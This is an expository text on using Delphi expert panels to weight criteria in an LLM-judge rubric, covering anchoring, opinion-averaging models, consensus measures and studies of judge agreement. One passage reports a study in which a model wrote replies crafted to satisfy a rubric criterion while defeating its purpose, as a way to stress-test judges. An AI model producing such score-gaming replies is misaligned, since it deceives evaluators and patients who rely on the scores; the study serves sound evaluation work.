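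The clinicians would weight the criteria again before seeing the numbers. They should then see the full distribution and both of their own earlier ratings. If there are enough patients and clinicians to keep individuals anonymous, the facilitator should also show each group's ratings separately. The clinicians could then change their weights one last time.

The numbers are still useful at this stage. Someone who sees that everyone else rates a criterion much lower may have misunderstood it, and a split between patients and clinicians may need discussion. Wright and Rowe conclude in *Group-based judgmental forecasting* that changes of opinion after a group exchange are most likely to be appropriate when the group is mixed and minority opinion has some protection. Letting panelists read the minority's reasons before they know it is a minority provides some of that protection.

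Showing the panel the reasons before the distribution also helps the team see what moved the ratings. Suppose the weights for C start at 3, 4, 7, 8 and 9, barely change after the panel reads the reasons, and become 6, 6, 7, 7 and 7 after it sees the distribution. The final agreement is then probably due more to the numbers than to the arguments, and the facilitator should ask the people who moved what changed their minds. If the weights move after the panel reads the reasons and then stay where they are, there is stronger evidence that the arguments persuaded the panel.

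No trial has tested this order with people writing a rubric, and it adds a rating step. A team that can run only one round of feedback could put the reasons at the top of the questionnaire, put the distribution below them, and leave out the average. If the panel needs to see the draft's weights, they should appear only with the final distribution, as one person's unsigned ratings among the others.

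## Why ratings converge and when to stop

Feedback can make a panel's rubric weights converge without reducing the first draft's influence. A simple averaging model shows how this happens and why the usual tests for ending a Delphi don't detect it.

### A model of averaging

Let *p* be the weight a panellist would privately give a criterion and *d* the weight in the draft. The draft's pull, *a*, runs from 0 for someone who ignores the draft to 1 for someone who copies it. The panellist's first answer is

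*x* = (1 − *a*)*p* + *ad*.

In each later round, everyone sees the group's mean and moves a fraction *k* of the way towards it.

Suppose nine clinicians weight criterion C of the blood-pressure rubric, "asks which other medicines the patient takes". Their private weights are 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 7 and 7. This time the draft gives C a 9, which adds no information the clinicians don't already have. The table shows their answers when *a* is 0.3 and *k* is 0.4. The standard deviation measures how far the weights typically lie from their mean.

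| Private weight | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| 4 (two clinicians) | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 6 | 6.9 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| 7 (three clinicians) | 7.6 | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| **Mean: 5** | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| **Standard deviation: 1.76** | 1.23 | 0.74 | 0.44 |

The draft raises the mean rating from 5 to 6.2, which is 0.3 of the distance from 5 to 9. The mean then stays at 6.2 because the clinicians above it lower their ratings by the same total amount as those below it raise theirs. Each round of feedback multiplies the spread by 1 − *k*, or 0.6. By the third answer, the ratings have lost almost two-thirds of their initial spread, but the mean is still 1.2 points higher than it would have been without the draft.

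Those 1.2 points change which reply the judge prefers. With the other weights as drafted, the reply with the warning signs wins if C has a weight of 5 but loses 16 to 16.2 if C has a weight of 6.2.

The draft also makes the panel look more united. It draws all nine clinicians towards the same number, so the standard deviation of their first answers is 1.23 instead of 1.76, before they receive any feedback. Without a draft, it would fall from 1.76 to 1.06 in the second round and 0.64 in the third. A facilitator who stopped once the standard deviation fell below 0.5 would therefore accept the third answers from the panel that saw the draft, but ask the other panel for another round.

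A similar panel with a draft weight of 1 would converge just as closely on 3.8, and only comparing the two panels' results would reveal the first draft's pull.

Real panels roughly follow this pattern. *Experiments in Delphi Methodology* (Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer, 1975) reports that in its transport-planning exercise, people further from the most common rating were more likely to move towards it. But in the five schizophrenia panels described earlier, almost nine in ten answers didn't change, so the fraction *k* is best read as an average over many people who don't move and a few who move a long way.

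### What would move the mean

New reasons can lead panellists to change their ratings in ways other than moving toward the mean. If the emergency physician's argument about ambulances persuades every clinician to lower their rating of C by one point, the mean falls to 5.2, regardless of how the feedback affects the spread.

Outputs that contradict the draft can have the same effect. Suppose the clinicians grade the two replies themselves and prefer the one with the warning signs. When they see that the judge prefers the other, they have a reason to lower C. With the other weights fixed, their preferred reply comes first only if C is below 6.

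The mean also moves if some panellists yield less than others. Say the two clinicians who gave the lowest weights are the best informed and never change their answers, while the other seven move 0.4 of the way towards the group mean each round. The mean falls from 6.2 to 6.04 and then to 5.90. If the rounds continued indefinitely, the seven would settle at 4.45, midway between the two holdouts' answers of 4.1 and 4.8.

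This could correct the panel or mislead it, because the model represents knowledge and stubbornness in the same way. A single stubborn clinician at 7.6 would eventually draw everyone else up to 7.6. The two well-informed holdouts had also read the draft. Their private weights averaged 2.5, so the final 4.45 still includes the draft's pull, which would have disappeared only if they had resisted both the draft and the majority.

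A facilitator can't count on the right people to keep their ratings. Scheibe and colleagues measured several kinds of confidence among their planners and found only sketchy evidence that less confident people moved more towards the centre.

### The DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen models

The statistician Morris DeGroot published a general form of this model in 1974. Each person's next opinion is a weighted average of everyone's current opinions:

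*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ(*t*).

Here *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight that person *i* gives to person *j*'s opinion, and each person's weights add up to 1. In the example above, every clinician gives 0.64 to their own last answer and about 0.04 to each colleague's. If all the members influence one another, at least indirectly, and each gives some weight to their own view, their opinions converge on a single weighted average of the first answers, in which more influential people count for more.

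If the draft pulls every panellist equally at the start, its share of the final number is always *a*, no matter who is influential. Printing the draft's weight in every questionnaire is worse, because the draft then acts like a tenth panellist who never changes their answer. If it influences everyone at least a little in every round, the whole panel eventually converges on the draft's weight of 9.

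DeGroot's model implies complete agreement in the end, which many panels never reach. In 1990 Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen proposed a version in which people keep returning to their starting opinion:

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *s*ᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ) *x*ᵢ(0).

Here *s*ᵢ measures how open person *i* is to influence, and *x*ᵢ(0) is their starting opinion. Suppose each of the nine clinicians gives a weight of 0.4 to the group's mean and 0.6 to their own first answer in every round. The standard deviation falls to 0.74 and stays there, so the panel remains divided, but the mean is still 6.2.

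If the clinicians instead return to the weights they recorded before seeing the draft, the mean falls from 6.2 to 5.48, then 5.19, and keeps approaching 5, while the standard deviation settles at 1.06. This panel agrees less than the one in the table but ends up much closer to what its members privately thought. That is another reason to remind panellists of their original weights, although real people may not return to them so consistently.

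### Sackman and the light in the dark room

Sackman called the agreement that Delphi panels reach "specious consensus". He thought agreement was authentic only if people had learned from one another through new information and open argument. He argued that showing panellists the group's median in effect gives them the correct answer.

His main comparison was with Muzafer Sherif's experiments of the 1930s. A fixed point of light in a completely dark room appears to drift, because the eye has nothing to compare it with. Sherif first had people estimate the movement alone, then in groups of two or three who heard each other's estimates. The individual estimates differed, but by the fourth session they had converged on a group norm.

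Sackman found Delphi startlingly similar to Sherif's experiments. Delphi panels, too, converge most after the first feedback and change little after three or four rounds. He also pointed out that Sherif could easily shift people's estimates by suggestion, and thought a Delphi director could do the same by choosing which comments to send back. He added that even determined holdouts may give in by the third or fourth round to spare everyone another round of the same questions.

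The wide spread of first-round answers in some studies supports Sackman's suspicion. In one study he cites, experts' estimates of the average value of a future kind of electronic payment ranged from one cent to $100. Sackman says most investigators didn't report how widely the first answers varied, so readers couldn't see how much disagreement the later rounds had removed.

OBrien (1978), in *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning*, recounts that Helmer defended Delphi by calling Sackman's critique a "singularly vituperative attack" that rested almost entirely on misconception, though he accepted that many other criticisms of the method were justified. The journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted a whole issue to replies. Twiss thought Sackman's conclusions lacked empirical support but could not be dismissed entirely, partly because RAND had published them.

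A more useful defence is that the experiments tested conditions unlike those of a real panel. *Delphi* (1991), a review by Rowe, Wright and Bolger, argues that the typical laboratory Delphi differs in important ways from the original concept, for example in how much the panellists know. Clinicians have knowledge to share, unlike people guessing at a light, and one who lowers a weight after reading a good argument isn't responding to mere suggestion.

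But the defenders can't cite convergence as evidence for their side. In the averaging model, the spread also falls fastest after the first feedback, whether the panellists are experts or guessing. Convergence therefore doesn't distinguish authentic from specious consensus. This is a weaker claim than Sackman's, but it should worry anyone who reports convergence as a success. Even Linstone and Turoff, who edited the 1975 handbook on Delphi, accepted that an "unnatural overconsensus" was possible, with conformists giving in temporarily and only on paper.

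Like Sherif's subjects, a rubric panel has no known answer to check against. But its members can read real replies and see how the LLM judge scores them, so they can base their ratings on more than each other's.

### Measures of consensus

Most panels declare consensus when a number passes a threshold. A common measure is percentage agreement, the share of panellists whose ratings fall in a chosen range. In the surgical Delphis described earlier, for example, the threshold was ratings of 7 or higher from at least 70% of a group.

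The choice of range can decide the result. Rounded to whole numbers, the nine clinicians' third answers are 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 7. Only three of the nine are 7 or higher, so C fails the surgical rule. But every answer is within one point of the median, so C would easily pass a rule that counted ratings near the median.

Another choice is the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the ratings. Scheibe and colleagues give the example of a two-point limit on a ten-point scale. The clinicians' middle half runs from 6 to 7. Without the draft, their third answers would round to 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 6, and the middle half would run from 5 to 6. The range is one point with or without the draft, so the panel passes either way, although the draft has moved the median from 5 to 6.

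OBrien objects that the interquartile range describes only half the panel and so can't represent a majority. If nine panellists give ratings of 1, 2, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 9 and 9, the middle half runs from 6 to 7, but four of them are well outside it. OBrien also cites researchers who found clusters of panellists with similar opinions and thought decision-makers would learn more from an analysis of these subgroups than from a single group opinion.

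For ranked criteria, researchers often use Kendall's coefficient of concordance, *W*. It is 1 if everyone ranks the criteria in the same order and close to 0 if the rankings have almost nothing in common. Many researchers treat values above about 0.7 as strong agreement. To calculate it, the facilitator adds up the ranks each criterion received and finds *S*, the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. For *m* panellists and *n* criteria,

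*W* = 12*S* / [*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)].

Suppose five clinicians rank criteria A to D, with 1 for the most important, and the rank totals are 6, 10, 15 and 19. The average total is 12.5, so *S* is 97 and *W* is 0.78.

A high Kendall's *W* is weak support for a weighted rubric, because *W* measures agreement on the order of the weights and not on the distances between them. One clinician might weight the four criteria 9, 8, 7 and 6, and another 9, 3, 2 and 1. They agree perfectly on the order. But with the first set of weights, the reply without warning signs scores higher, by 21 points to 17, and with the second, the other reply does, by 12 to 6.

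### Stability in a divided panel

Scheibe and colleagues proposed a measure of stability that would preserve a clear split, because a split that persists despite the pressure to converge is an important finding.

The calculation compares how many people chose each rating in two successive rounds. In this example, a panel of ten, including clinicians and patients, assigns a weight to criterion D (plain language).

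| Weight for D | Round two | Round three | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 people | 1 person | 1 |
| 3 | 3 people | 4 people | 1 |
| 8 | 4 people | 4 people | 0 |
| 9 | 1 person | 1 person | 0 |

The differences add up to 2. A person who changes a rating leaves one row and joins another, so the facilitator divides by 2 to get a net change of one person, or 10% of the panel. Scheibe and colleagues counted a change below 15% as stable. By that standard this panel is stable, although the middle half of its ratings runs from 3 to 8 and its median, 5.5, is a weight that nobody chose.

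In the transport exercise, ratings of the safety goal changed by 28.6% between rounds one and two and by 9.5% between rounds two and three. By the third round, eight of the nine goals had stabilized. The exception, a goal about the transport system's appearance, went from 24% to 33%.

Scheibe and colleagues admit that no statistical theory supports the 15% cut-off. They chose it because about 15% of people who had already given the most common rating still changed their rating in the next round, which suggested a background level of movement. The cut-off suits their panel of 21 better than a small one, because with six panellists or fewer, a single net change exceeds 15%. A panel that small counts as stable only if the distribution doesn't change at all.

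The measure also misses some movement. If one panellist goes from 3 to 8 and another from 8 to 3, the measured change is zero. A move from 5 to 6 counts as much as one from 1 to 9. To see whether individuals have made up their minds, a facilitator should also check how many people changed their ratings, and by how much.

Stability cannot rule out anchoring either. The goal for which the organisers gave false feedback also passed the stability test, with a change of 14% in the third round. The nine anchored clinicians would pass after a fourth round, when their rounded answers change by 11%, but their mean would still be 6.2.

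### Agreement among simulated experts

A simulation shows how much agreement conformity can produce by itself. In *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*, Birko, Dove and Özdemir (2015) gave simulated experts random first ratings from 1 to 10. In each of two further rounds, the experts moved some fraction of the way towards the mean of the nearest cluster, a group of three neighbouring ratings that many experts had chosen. This fraction, which they call the group conformity index, ran from 0 (no movement) to 1 (moving all the way to the mean).

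The experts had no knowledge and gave no reasons, so any agreement beyond chance came from conformity. Birko and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times. The table gives the largest difference in each measure as they varied either conformity or the number of experts. When they varied conformity, they used 20 experts and 12 questions.

| Measure | Varying conformity from 0 to 1 | Varying panel size from 6 to 50 |
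|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa (agreement beyond chance) | 0.504 | 0.021 |
| Share of pairs of experts who agree | 0.480 | 0.015 |
| Share choosing the most popular rating | 0.429 | 0.116 |
| Share in the most popular cluster | 0.200 | 0.130 |
| Interquartile range, as a share of the scale | 0.083 | 0.396 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it did not correct for conformity. Conformity also changed the share of questions with a unanimous answer by 0.25, although 20 random ratings would almost never all match. The number of questions, which ranged from 6 to 40, hardly affected any of the measures.

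In the simulation, the interquartile range changed by only about 0.75 points as conformity varied, but that doesn't make it a safe measure for every panel. The simulated experts joined the nearest cluster, so separate clusters could survive and keep the interquartile range wide. In the averaging model, everyone moves towards the same mean, so the interquartile range shrinks quickly. The way people conform determines which measure is distorted most, and a facilitator usually doesn't know how a panel conforms.

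The interquartile range was also the measure most sensitive to panel size, changing by about 3.6 points as the panel grew from 6 to 50 experts. A threshold taken from a large study may therefore not suit a rubric panel of six. Birko and colleagues acknowledge that their experts responded only to numbers, whereas written comments matter in real Delphis. Their results suggest that a rise in agreement could come from conformity, but can't show how much of the agreement in a real panel does.

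### When to end the rounds

In the classical procedure that Rowe and Wright describe, rounds continue until the answers show some stability. In practice, panels seldom go beyond one or two further rounds after the first. More rounds may not help much. OBrien cites a study in which rounds after the first narrowed the spread of answers but yielded little other useful information.

Stopping only when the panel agrees is a poor rule because it encourages the facilitator to keep going until the holdouts tire. It can also favour a panel that started from a seed draft, as the earlier calculation with a limit of 0.5 showed. In the privacy-metrics study described earlier, the organisers used a better rule and checked for stability first, then agreement.

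A rubric team could decide before the first rating what counts as stable, what counts as agreement, and how many rounds it will run at most. Scheibe and colleagues would return only the unstable items to the panel, which also saves panelists work. Repeating a question with the same summary mostly tires the panel, so a criterion that is stable but divided should go back only if there is something new to consider, such as an unanswered argument, a better wording or a reply that the judge scored badly.

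The facilitator can also check whether the agreement lasts. OBrien cites two studies in which convergence tended to fade as the time between rounds grew. The team could ask the panel to weight the criteria again a few weeks later, without showing the earlier results. If the old split reappears, the panelists had probably deferred to the group only temporarily.

This check has limits. People rate inconsistently, so some of the spread in ratings will return even if nobody has changed their mind. Agreement that lasts could still come from the draft, because panellists may remember it or go back to first answers that it had already influenced.

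The final report should give the full distribution of ratings for every round, so readers can see how much the panel disagreed at the start and when that disagreement disappeared. It should also include any private weights the panel wrote before seeing the draft.

### Recording lasting disagreement

Some disagreements remain after any reasonable number of rounds. Birko and colleagues warn that pushing for consensus can stifle real differences and create an artificial consensus. They describe a divided panel as a set of clusters, each with its own consensus. A team writing a rubric has to turn those clusters into something an LLM judge can use.

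If panellists have different situations in mind, the team can write separate criteria. On criterion C, the emergency physician is thinking of patients who need an ambulance, and the pharmacist of those who need advice about tablets. Both could support these replacements:

- If the patient describes warning signs, the reply gives emergency advice before asking any questions.
- If the patient describes none, the reply asks which other medicines the patient takes.

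Only one of the two new criteria applies to any given patient, so the split doesn't count the same quality twice. The panel would then weight both criteria. If the ratings for each are now close together, the old criterion combined two questions. If they remain far apart, the clinicians probably have different priorities, and more splitting won't help.

When panel members differ in their priorities, the team can keep alternative weights. In the stable panel above, half the members gave plain language (D) a 2 or 3 and half gave it an 8 or 9. With criteria A to C weighted as in the original draft, a weight of 3 for D puts the reply with warning signs ahead by 16 points to 15. A weight of 8 puts the other reply ahead by 20 to 16. The median of 5.5 also puts the other reply ahead, by 17.5 to 16, so using it would settle the dispute in favour of the members who rated plain language highly, without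 making that choice explicit.

The team can instead calculate the scores with each cluster's weight. This takes almost no extra work when the judge decides each criterion separately, because new weights change only the arithmetic. If the same reply comes first under both weights, the panel doesn't need to agree on one. Otherwise, the team can report both results. Scheibe and colleagues suggest going further and using the whole distribution of weights in an evaluation. Here the team would calculate the result with each panellist's weight for D and report that each reply comes first under five of the ten weights.

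If a team needs a single ranking, for example to choose which chatbot to release, someone has to pick a set of weights. The record should name that person and give their reason. Otherwise, readers may mistake a decision by the project lead for the panel's consensus.

When only one or two people disagree, a minority note may be enough. It should state how many people dissent, what weight or wording they would prefer, why, and what evidence would change their minds. If the team doesn't split criterion C, the note might read: "Two of the nine clinicians would give this no more than 3, because questions can delay emergency care. They would reconsider if the judge reliably failed replies that put questions before emergency advice."

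The note belongs in the rubric's records, not in the judge's instructions, where it could confuse the scoring. When new replies arrive from patients with warning signs, the team can use the note to check whether the judge makes the mistake the two clinicians predicted, and reopen the criterion if it does.

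## Whether agreement brings accuracy

In studies using questions with known answers, Delphi panels usually became modestly more accurate as they converged. A rubric has no known answer, and the recent evidence on LLM judges is less encouraging, because judges can agree more with each other without agreeing more with people.

### Delphi on questions with known answers

Dalkey ran ten experiments at RAND in 1968 with students from the University of California, Los Angeles. Fourteen groups of 11 to 30 people gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 almanac questions. More often than not, face-to-face discussion made a group's estimate less accurate, while anonymous feedback made it more accurate.

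Even without feedback, a group's median is always at least as close to the true answer as half of the individual answers are. If the truth is 60 and five people answer 20, 40, 50, 70 and 90, the median is off by 10, and no individual answer is closer. But the median can't correct an error that everyone shares. If all five have read something that raises each of their answers by 30, the median becomes 80 and is off by 20. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, warn that apparent consensus may then make a group more confident in its biased answer.

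Dalkey found that the average error rose linearly with the spread of the first answers. A rubric team could therefore treat widely scattered private weights as a sign that the panel lacks information. A narrow spread is a less reliable sign of accuracy, because feedback or a shared draft can also produce it, as the averaging model showed.

How much the students changed their answers depended on how far those answers were from the group's median and from the truth. The students had seen only the median, so the link with the truth suggests that some of them had a sense of how much they knew.

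Rowe and Wright reviewed the experiments that followed and counted 12 studies in which Delphi panels did better than a simple average of separate answers or of the panel's own first answers, two in which they did worse, and two with no substantial difference. Delphi panels did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one. For this second comparison, they report one tie in their abstract but list two in the text, plus a study in which Delphi did better on almanac questions and worse on forecasts.

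Of the 12 studies that favored Delphi, only five found a significant improvement over the rounds, and two of those may have used the same data. In another five, Delphi was better more often than not, or by an amount that could have been due to chance. The other two found an improvement only under certain conditions. In one of these, panels became better at predicting when an event would happen but not whether it would.

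In the other, Jolson and Rossow (1971) compared staff of a computing company with naval personnel. Over the rounds, each panel became more accurate on almanac questions from its own field and less accurate on questions from outside it. The feedback therefore seems to have helped when a panel had some knowledge to share. A panel of clinicians might improve its judgment of what a patient needs to hear, but gain nothing from exchanging guesses about how an LLM judge will read a phrase.

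More rounds don't guarantee more accuracy either. Rowe and Wright cite Brockhoff (1975), whose panels became more accurate up to the third round and less accurate after it. Erffmeyer, Erffmeyer and Lane (1986) found improvement only up to the fourth round. Panels generally keep converging as the rounds continue, so a late round may increase agreement while accuracy stays the same or falls. Two studies can't establish the best number of rounds, but they add to the case against continuing until everyone agrees.

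Bolger and colleagues call a change of mind for the better "virtuous opinion change". A facilitator might confuse how often people change their answers with whether the new answers are better. In their experiment, people made a forecast, saw other opinions and could then revise. People were least likely to revise when they saw an intermediate number of opinions, but the number of opinions had no effect on how much the forecasts improved.

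The experiment simulated a group, so a real panel might behave differently. Still, a facilitator who reports that most clinicians revised their weights after reading the feedback has shown that the feedback influenced them, but not that the new weights are more accurate.

### Testing a rubric on held-out replies

Delphi's record on factual questions only partly supports using it to write rubrics, because a rubric's weights have no known correct values. A team can check whether the judge, using the agreed rubric, reaches the same verdicts as experts who have considered each reply carefully. This check needs replies that nobody used while writing or revising the rubric.

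For the blood-pressure chatbot, the team could set aside 100 pairs of replies before the first round. Once the panel has finished, clinicians who have never seen the rubric would choose the better reply in each pair, and the judge would score the same pairs. Panellists shouldn't do the choosing, because after weeks with a draft they may judge replies by its criteria and overlook what it omits. The clinicians should compare whole replies, since marking only criteria A to D couldn't reveal a missing criterion or a bad weight.

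The team should run the judge with the original draft as well as the agreed rubric. Suppose the judge matches the clinicians on 70 of 100 pairs with the draft and on 76 with the agreed rubric. This is weak evidence that the agreed rubric is better, because only pairs where the two rubrics lead to different results help to compare them. If the judge matches the clinicians with both rubrics on 66 pairs and with neither on 20, only 14 pairs remain, ten favouring the agreed rubric and four the draft. If the rubrics were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time. If the team revises the rubric after seeing these results, it needs new pairs for the next test.

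*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of this kind, comparing its method with five other automatic ways of writing a general rubric. Most of these start from records of people's preferences between responses. Each method produced a rubric from 1,000 pairs of responses, and judges then used it on 3,000 other pairs. Roy and colleagues ran this test on four collections of preferences. The table also shows agreement between the judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement.

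| Method of writing the rubric | Agreement between judges (alpha) | Match with human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 68.2% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 67.5% |
| PReMISE, first version | 0.53 | 65.0% |
| AutoRule | 0.51 | 68.2% |
| PReMISE, after selecting criteria | 0.50 | 68.6% |
| CritiQ | 0.36 | 68.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 68.7% |

The rubric with the least agreement between judges matched human preferences best, though by a margin too small to matter. Roy and colleagues used partly different judges to measure agreement and the match with human preferences. Few of Auto-Rubric's criteria apply to any one prompt, so its agreement score (alpha) is hard to compare with the others. Even so, judge agreement would have given a team little idea which of these rubrics would match human preferences best.

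PReMISE improved when Roy and colleagues kept only the criteria that tended to favour the response people had preferred. The first version had also included criteria that told responses apart without tracking their quality. Length, for example, differs in many pairs, but the longer response may win only half the time. Experts could easily agree on whether a reply is long, but that would not make length worth rewarding.

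With the smallest judge, the improved rubric did worse than no rubric. A held-out test should therefore include the judge without a rubric. If the panel's criteria don't beat that baseline, the judge may be unable to apply them, or they may mislead it.

Testing a rubric on ordinary replies can also miss faults. Roy and colleagues had a model write responses that aimed for a high score on a criterion while violating its purpose. On the blood-pressure rubric, such a reply might tell the patient to take the extra tablet and then add, "Never change your dose without asking your doctor," to satisfy criterion B. Rewording the criteria cut the rate of successful deceptions from 46.4% to 36.0%, but agreement with human preferences on ordinary pairs hardly changed. The deception rates are approximate, because another model decided which responses violated the criterion. A team could ask someone who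 has read the rubric to write a few such replies for its held-out set.

### Five judges and the clauses they disputed

A held-out test needs experts' time, so a team may be tempted to use several LLM judges instead. If the judges disagree about a criterion, its wording is presumably unclear, and the team can revise the wording until they agree. Han and Kim tested this idea in October 2026, and they measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

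α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ.

Here *D*ₒ is the disagreement observed and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if the same verdicts were assigned to the replies at random. Suppose two judges both pass five replies, both fail three and disagree on two, so *D*ₒ is 0.2. Together they gave 12 passes and 8 fails. Two verdicts drawn at random from those 20 would differ with probability 2 × 12 × 8 / (20 × 19), or about 0.505. Alpha is then 1 − 0.2/0.505, or 0.60.

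If the judges had instead both passed eight replies and disagreed on two, they would still agree 80% of the time, but alpha would be −0.06, because judges who pass nearly everything would agree that often by chance. On a scale from 1 to 5, researchers can also give more weight to disagreements between scores that are further apart.

Han and Kim used GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and three Claude models as judges. The judges scored news summaries from the SummEval dataset, medical responses from HealthBench and chat replies from the USR dataset, all of which people had already rated. A model split the SummEval and USR rubrics into smaller clauses, while HealthBench already had 34 separate criteria.

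The judges first applied every clause to a fifth of the material. For each clause, Han and Kim calculated how often each of the ten pairs of judges disagreed. They then selected the most disputed clauses, up to five for each quality the rubrics measured. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote each selected clause once. It received the items that had divided the judges and the judges' reasons, but no human ratings. Some clauses also gained examples of a pass and a fail.

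To test whether choosing the disputed clauses mattered, Han and Kim prepared a control rubric. The same model, following the same instructions, rewrote an equal number of clauses drawn at random from those it had not selected. All five judges then scored the remaining four-fifths of the material with each version of the rubric.

| Dataset | Change in judges' alpha from the original rubric | Difference in judges' alpha from the control | Change in agreement with people from the original rubric |
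|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| USR | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

The last column gives rank correlations for SummEval and USR, and macro F1 for HealthBench. Macro F1 weights performance on "met" and "not met" verdicts equally, so a judge can't score well by marking everything "met".

On SummEval, rewriting the disputed clauses clearly made the judges agree more, while rewriting random clauses did not. The judges had therefore been interpreting the disputed clauses differently. But they did not come detectably closer to the three experts who had rated the summaries. The 95% confidence interval for the change ran from −0.037 to 0.021, so a small improvement or decline remains possible.

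None of the changes on the other two datasets was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The HealthBench result is weak evidence either way, because the model rewrote only five of the 34 criteria. Those five applied to 15% of the test cases, and none of them gained examples. On USR, the judges already agreed fairly well on several qualities.

The control gave slightly better agreement with people than the rewritten disputed clauses on all three datasets. Those differences could be due to chance, but their direction fits Han and Kim's explanation. A model that rewrites an ambiguous clause has to settle on one meaning, and without human ratings it has no evidence of which meaning people had in mind.

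Suppose criterion B is "warns against changing the dose without asking the prescriber", and the judges disagree about whether "talk to your doctor about your tablets" satisfies it. A model might add to the criterion that the reply must explicitly tell the patient not to change the dose. All five judges would then fail the reply. If the clinicians thought the reply was good enough, the judges would have gone from partly agreeing with them to unanimously disagreeing. Han and Kim suggest using disputes between judges to find unclear clauses, and using human verdicts or the original instructions to settle what those clauses mean.

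This study examined models that came to agree and didn't test a human panel. Clinicians who disagree about criterion B can ask each other what they meant, and they choose a wording with patients' needs in mind. Their agreement may therefore improve a rubric in a way that agreement between models does not. Han and Kim's result doesn't count against Delphi, but it means that a panel can't confirm its rubric by showing that several judges apply it consistently.

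The study also used only one model to rewrite clauses, and that model came from the same family as three of the judges, so its wording may have been easier for those judges to follow.

In a preliminary check, Han and Kim noticed a fault that a panel can easily avoid. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the response does not ask the user follow-up questions. Two judges marked it as met for a response that contained only questions. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, correctly explained that the response failed the criterion but still marked it as met. This mistake is less likely when a criterion describes what a good reply does and "yes" is the favourable answer.

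### Why judges can agree and be wrong

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, found a similar gap without changing any rubric. Five models, including the older GPT-4, scored 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people had independently scored every answer. The table shows the average correlation between two models, between two people, and between a model and a person.

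| Quality scored | Judge and judge | Person and person | Judge and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| No made-up content | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Meets the task's requirements | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the first two qualities, which Mukherjee and colleagues class as subjective, the LLM judges agreed with each other about as well as people did. But their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% as high as the agreement among people. On the task's requirements, which a rater can verify, the figure was 88%. The verifiable category includes only this one rubric, and the gap varied greatly from language to language, almost disappearing in Telugu.

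Criteria A to C in the blood-pressure rubric are fairly easy to verify, since the reply either lists the warning signs or doesn't. Criterion D, plain language, is closer to the first row of the table. A team with limited expert time should spend more of it on criteria like D, even if its judges seem to agree on them.

Averaging scores from more judges removed some of the individual errors but left the preferences the judges shared. On verifiable requirements, the average of two judges was closer to the human ratings than a typical person was. On the other two qualities, the average of all five was not, and Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that adding any number of similar judges would not change that.

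Mukherjee and colleagues also describe how comparing a judge with the average of several people's scores can make it look better than it is. The average contains less random error than one person's score, so the judge correlates better with it. On the task's requirements, the judges' correlation rises from 0.42 to 0.52 when the comparison is with the average of all three people, and it then appears to exceed the correlation of 0.47 between two individuals. For a fair comparison, a team should leave out one expert and compare both the judge and that expert with the others.

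Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) propose in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* that one reason judges agree is that they reward the same surface features, such as confident tone and neat formatting. In their main example, a model wrote a pitch to investors for a company offering paid school tutoring in China. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the pitch 9.9 out of 10 and Claude 4.5 Opus gave it 9.3, although China had banned such businesses in 2021. When the judges had to write down relevant knowledge of the field before scoring, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, while Gemini's score stayed at 9.9.

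Song and colleagues then varied how much of a rubric three judges shared. When each judge wrote its own rubric, the average correlation between their scores was about 0.24. It rose to about 0.62 when the judges wrote their own criteria under five shared headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity), even though the headings contained no advice about what counts as good content or good style.

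Some of that increase is unsurprising, because judges that measure different qualities should give different scores even if all of them measure well. Song and colleagues had no human ratings, so they can't say which scores were more accurate. They also tried the different levels of sharing on the outputs of only two models. But their result suggests that a team shouldn't be too reassured when three judges score replies similarly with the panel's rubric, since the rubric's structure may be producing the similarity. A first draft with poorly chosen headings could make judges look just as reliable.

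Agreement also depends on the level at which a team measures it. When Song and colleagues averaged scores over 100 writing tasks, the judges ranked 32 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but on individual outputs the correlation was only 0.72. Easy comparisons between very good and very bad models hid disagreements about single responses. A clinic can test its judge on average scores if it wants to pick the better of two chatbots, but it has to test the judge on individual replies if it wants to block unsafe ones.

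### Changing the wording for the judge

Huynh and colleagues used human scores as the target when they tested which rubric edits help. The human scorers kept the original rubric, and only the judge received an edited version. Similarly, a rubric team can have the panel decide what a good reply contains, then have someone adjust the judge's instructions until its verdicts match the panel's on replies set aside for that purpose.

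The largest gain came from asking about one criterion at a time. In a task about following instructions, GPT-4o answered a list of yes-or-no questions about each response. Its rank correlation with human graders was 0.17 when it received all the questions at once and 0.46 when it received them separately. Llama 3.1, another older model, improved by almost as much. When given the whole list, the models had leaned heavily towards answering "yes".

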